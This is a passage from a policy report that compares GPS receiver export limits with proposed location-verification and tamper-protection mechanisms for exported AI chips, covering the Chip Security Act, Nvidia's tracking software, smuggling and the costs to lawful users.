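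The Act's requirements seem to have become looser. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises a version that required built-in location verification within 180 days. Under that version, the Commerce Department would also have studied other measures, including tamper protection, for up to a year and could have required them later. Eastland describes the December text as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion. The inventory monitoring option might be easier to satisfy with software that Nvidia already offers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says an earlier draft excluded consumer hardware and prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process.

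For exported AI chips, the Act would create the kind of direct requirement that many people wrongly believe exists for GPS receivers.

The Commerce Department considered something closer to the GPS approach in October 2023. It asked for proposals for hardware that would limit the training of large, dangerous AI models, and said chips with such hardware could be exempt from some controls. CNAS proposes easier licences for chips with location verification. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes letting some countries buy more chips if those chips have a government security certificate. Under both proposals, a company that adds a restriction can sell to a larger market, much as receiver makers could.

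Chinese companies can also use AI chips without importing them, by renting them in foreign data centres. In November 2026 the department responded with a rule requiring those data centres to do more to restrict remote access. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* adds that exporters will need a licence to send advanced chips to companies with headquarters in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule was due to take effect after 90 days.

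### Nvidia's software and China's objections

Nvidia long resisted mandatory tracking. An industry group that includes the company called the technology untested and possibly infeasible. In July 2025, trade associations asked Congress for a full feasibility review before it passed any law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a tracking feature could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips.

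Even so, Nvidia developed its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which runs on the customer's servers and estimates each chip's location from data about the chip and network delays. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, a Chinese-language report, stresses that the software is neither a GPS tracker in the chip nor a remote off switch.

*Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware, early November 2026) described the software as voluntary except for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

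The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, which is less than a tenth of the number in the H20 orders alone. Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but has not said what happens to customers who don't comply. A smuggler could choose not to install the software, so its value depends on whether anyone investigates the missing chips.

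China objected to the idea before any such requirement existed. In 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors, or hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a chip, in the H20. Nvidia's security chief replied that there was no such thing as a good secret backdoor. Checking a chip's reply time doesn't require a backdoor, but a foreign customer may not trust an American company's assurance of that.

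The Institute for Security and Technology points out that China can also respond by blocking imports of American chips, or by allowing them only if the buyer purchases Chinese ones too. GPS receiver makers never faced this problem on a similar scale, because few customers cared about the speed limit.

### Nobody has shown that the protection would hold

A limited search found no published results from 2026 on how well any of these mechanisms resist tampering. Nvidia designed the security features of its Hopper chips, which include the H100, to protect customers' data, and ruled "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. With an export control, the attacker may be the chip's owner, who could spend months working on it in a laboratory.

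CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimates that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate protection. It suggests starting with chips that show evidence of tampering, which would help wherever inspectors can visit. It also recommends a public prize for finding weaknesses in today's chips. A prize would produce some of the missing evidence fairly cheaply, because researchers could attack chips already on sale.

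Delay also has a drawback, since every chip sold without a mechanism adds to a stock that governments can't easily control later. O'Gara and colleagues therefore see particular value in mechanisms that companies can add to existing chips. But these mechanisms have the weakest protection, because they have to rely on the security hardware already in those chips.

### Who has compared AI with GPS?

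The only published comparison between GPS and AI found in a limited search is by Porteous and Kaplan, and it concerns Selective Availability, the deliberate errors in the civilian signal. They argue that the policy decayed because it degraded the signal predictably instead of withholding it, while the encryption that withheld the military signal lasted. They see a similar weakness in AI safeguards that send dangerous questions to a less capable model, because the stronger model keeps its abilities.

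They accept that broad limits may help for a time, but in the long run they favour "targeted denial", which means checking who customers are, refusing service to particular ones and monitoring use. They propose this for access to AI models, not for chips. The argument works best when a company runs the model on its own computers, because the company can then cut off one customer and keep serving the rest.

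Targeted denial is much harder once a chip is in someone else's data centre. The US military can jam GPS over a region without touching the receivers there, but there is no similar way to stop chips from a distance unless the maker has built one in. Porteous and Kaplan also acknowledge that AI has no single programme office or chokepoint, and that it changes much faster than GPS did.

Proposals for on-chip mechanisms cite precedents other than the GPS limits. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI chips to fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. CNAS cites the iPhone's security hardware as a good example and the Clipper chip, which gave the US government a way to read encrypted data, as a bad one. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) claims that remote restrictions on hardware have ample precedent, but it mentions GPS only as a way to locate chips.

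None of the proposals found for this report cites the GPS receiver limit. The comparison is therefore this report's own, and no specialist in chip policy is known to have examined it.

### Does the measurement track the harm?

A ballistic missile's range depends on its speed in the same way today as in 1991, so governments could keep the same receiver threshold for years.

Computing power is a less stable guide to what an AI model can do. CNAS notes that developers need less hardware each year to reach the same level of capability. If the computation needed for a dangerous capability halved every year, it would fall to 1/32 in five years, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 3 × 10²⁴ to catch the same capability. By then, many more harmless projects would exceed the lower threshold.

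A regulator can learn even less about harm from a chip's location. Checking the location shows whether the chip is where its export licence requires it to be, but a chip in an approved data centre can still train a model for someone in a restricted country. This kind of remote rental never triggers the location check, just as cruise missiles never triggered the limit in GPS receivers. Governments have to deal with it through rules for the companies that rent out the chips.

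### One device or many?

A missile needs only one working GPS receiver, but training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that number, while 100,000 such chips working together at full speed would take about 12 days.

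No single chip in such a run does anything unusual, so a limit like the one in a GPS receiver, which relies on what a single device measures about itself, would not detect the run. If a ceiling on each chip were high enough to allow ordinary work, the owner could avoid it by spreading the run over more chips.

The regulator can also benefit from the number of chips an AI developer needs. One receiver without the limit is enough for one missile, but ten unlocked chips are of very little use to an AI developer. If each chip needs careful physical work to unlock, doing it 100,000 times is a serious obstacle. The regulator loses this advantage if one laboratory finds a method that anyone can apply with a download, as happened with the mining limit. A few compromised chips might also be enough to defeat a link cap.

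### What does an adversary gain?

Few missile programmes, and even fewer ordinary owners, had much to gain from defeating the receiver limit. Demand for restricted AI chips is far stronger. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling has probably been extensive enough to undermine the American controls significantly. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

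At the H20's average price of about $12,000, 100,000 chips cost $1.2 billion. Spending another $100 million to find a way to unlock them all would add only about 8% to that. A government could spread that cost over many more chips, so protection strong enough to stop a small company might not stop a government.

However, smuggling a chip and unlocking it are separate obstacles. Today a smuggled chip works normally as soon as its new owner turns it on. A mechanism that required the owner to unlock the chip first would reduce its value, even if some buyers managed to unlock it. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly presents such features as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips and as a supplement to export controls.

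### Could buyers go elsewhere?

AI chips have an important advantage over GPS receivers as a target for export controls, because no university can manufacture a leading AI chip, while university engineers can build a receiver for use in orbit. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most leading AI chips, using equipment from a few specialised suppliers. If the United States and its allies agreed on a mechanism, they could have it built into nearly all new advanced chips.

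This advantage may not last. China has been expanding its production, and Transformer reports plans to triple China's AI chip output in a year, although Nvidia's Blackwell chips were still far better than any Chinese ones at the time. Restrictions could erode the advantage faster by giving foreign customers a reason to prefer Chinese chips that don't report to an American authority. The GPS receiver market shows how far supply can spread, but making advanced chips takes much more than published code and good engineers.

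Supporters of location checks expect them to increase exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that officials could approve more exports if they knew where the chips were. But if officials tighten the general controls anyway, customers will be tracked without getting easier access to chips.

### What would lawful users lose?

Most lawful users are unaffected by the receiver limit. At the other extreme, slower export chips give every buyer less performance, whatever the purpose. Caps on links between chips would affect scientists and companies that need large clusters for harmless work. Licences would leave a hospital or a bank dependent on an issuer that might suffer a cyberattack or come under political pressure.

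Location verification burdens lawful users the least, because a reply time gives only a rough distance and doesn't reveal what the chip is calculating. But poor connections could make honest customers look suspicious, especially near the border of a restricted country. Some data centres also keep their most sensitive systems off the internet for security, and chips in those systems can't reply to a distant server. Their owners would need an exemption, regular inspections or a trusted server inside the building.
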